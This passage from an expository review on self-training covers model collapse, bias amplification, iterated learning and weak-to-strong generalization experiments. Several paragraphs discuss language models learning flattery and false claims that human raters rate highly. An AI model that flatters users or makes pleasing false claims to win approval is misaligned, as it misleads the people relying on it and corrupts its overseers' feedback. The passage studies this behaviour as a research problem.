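With real openings, bias rose by more than a quarter in the first round while MMLU hardly moved. Perplexity improved from 16.1 to 13.6, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training data, so the improvement partly reflects the model's text becoming easier to predict. With examples, the same bias score stayed flat at first and MMLU fell, though the gap between men and women in how well the model identified their occupations widened. The evidence that bias worsens first is therefore mixed. In both versions, though, a developer who watched only perplexity would have seen steady progress.

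### Keeping human data in the mix

Hoang and colleagues kept real sentence pairs in every round of iterative back-translation, and Arazo and colleagues made sure every batch contained human-labelled images. Researchers have also tested keeping real data as a remedy for model collapse in models trained on generated text. Shumailov and colleagues reported this collapse in 2024 in a series of models, each trained on the previous one's output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse happens when synthetic data replace the earlier data, and that error stays bounded if the real and synthetic data accumulate.

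A toy model that estimates a single average shows why. The first batch of data is real, and each later batch comes from the current model. Every batch adds a random error with variance *v*. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up to *kv* after *k* rounds. If the batches accumulate, batch *k* is only one part in *k* of the total, so its error counts for 1/*k* as much, and the variance is

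$$v\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{k^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v\approx 1.64\,v$$

A preference for flattery is not a random error, though. Suppose selection shifts every synthetic batch by *b* in the same direction. With replacement, the average has moved by 99*b* after 100 rounds. With accumulation it has moved by

$$b\left(\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{100}\right)\approx 4.2\,b$$

and it continues to move, ever more slowly, without a limit. Suppose instead that a share *r* of every round's data is human and the rest is newly generated. The shift then levels off at *b*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 9*b* with 10% human data and *b* with 50%. In this toy case, accumulation controls random errors, but only a constant share of human data puts a limit on a consistent bias.

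Human data can correct a model's bias only if the data don't share it. Unlike real translation pairs, which are examples of translation, human ratings are evidence of what raters liked. Canavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models learned to make false claims that people rated highly. If raters enjoy flattery, keeping their ratings in the training data will preserve the model's flattery.

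Research on iterated learning explains where a consistent bias might come from. In iterated learning, each learner acquires a language from the previous learner's output, as children do from their parents. Under certain assumptions, a long chain of learners converges on the learners' prior biases, regardless of how the first speaker talked. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, cite a 2024 proof that repeated self-training amplifies a language model's prior biases in the same way if the model's learning from examples in its prompt resembles Bayesian inference.

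To test the idea, they trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on ten successive generations of generated text, starting each time from the original pretrained model. They measured compositionality, which is how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures (as in "Anna sent a letter to her aunt" and "The baker sold a cake to a tourist"). Without a filter, compositionality rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the seed text was artificially regular, it started at 0.52 and ended at 0.33, so very different seeds led to nearly the same result. A developer who stopped measuring after the third generation would have wrongly concluded that the loop was working.

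Filtering sustained compositionality when it kept the 70% of passages most useful for tasks such as question answering and summarisation, but not when it kept a random 70%. A larger model than the one being trained judged the passages, so the filter may have brought in outside knowledge. This result supports the old advice to filter on independent evidence. That advice is harder to follow for flattery, because Guo and colleagues' kind of test has no obvious equivalent there. A flattering summary of a business plan may still contain the correct answer to every factual question about the plan.

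### A weak teacher and a strong student

In ordinary self-training, the teacher and student know roughly the same things. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, studied a student that knows much more. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

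If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model with correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses this three-step comparison.

The students did learn some of their teachers' mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels, much like Grandvalet and Bengio's entropy minimisation from 2004. For the weakest teacher and strongest student, the typical recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The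 student's predictions were usually better than the labels in this setting, but rewarding confidence entrenches errors in a model with little knowledge. When the two models were close in size, the extra term made results slightly worse.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains such gains with the expansion conditions used for pseudo-labels. The student improves when it cannot copy the teacher's mistakes without getting similar examples wrong. The result includes Blum and Mitchell's co-training guarantee as a special case. *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models* (2022) had already applied co-training to language models by having GPT-3 or T0 exchange confident pseudo-labels with a smaller model.

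Their test used film reviews, and the teacher was a rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. A student that only counts words could copy this rule perfectly and learn nothing else, so the student was instead a simple classifier trained on a pretrained model's representation of each review. Among the negative reviews that the rule labelled, the rule was wrong on 11% and the student on 4%. Among the positive ones, the rule was wrong on 33% and the student on 35%. The measured expansion was weaker for positive reviews, and the theory correctly predicted an improvement only for the negative ones. The student was also right on most reviews containing neither word, although it had seen no such reviews in training.

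*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) offers a simpler account, in which the student's gain roughly equals its misfit with the teacher. But disagreement alone can't be enough, because on the positive reviews, Lang and colleagues' student disagreed with the rule 29% of the time and still made slightly more mistakes than the rule did.

The remedy worked least well on the task closest to alignment. When Burns and colleagues trained models to predict which ChatGPT responses people would prefer, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Training in smaller steps, through models of intermediate size, had helped with chess puzzles but brought no improvement here in early tests. Burns and colleagues also warn that a strong model may copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes, because pretraining text is full of human behaviour. For example,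 a model that knows what people like to hear could quickly learn flattery from their ratings.
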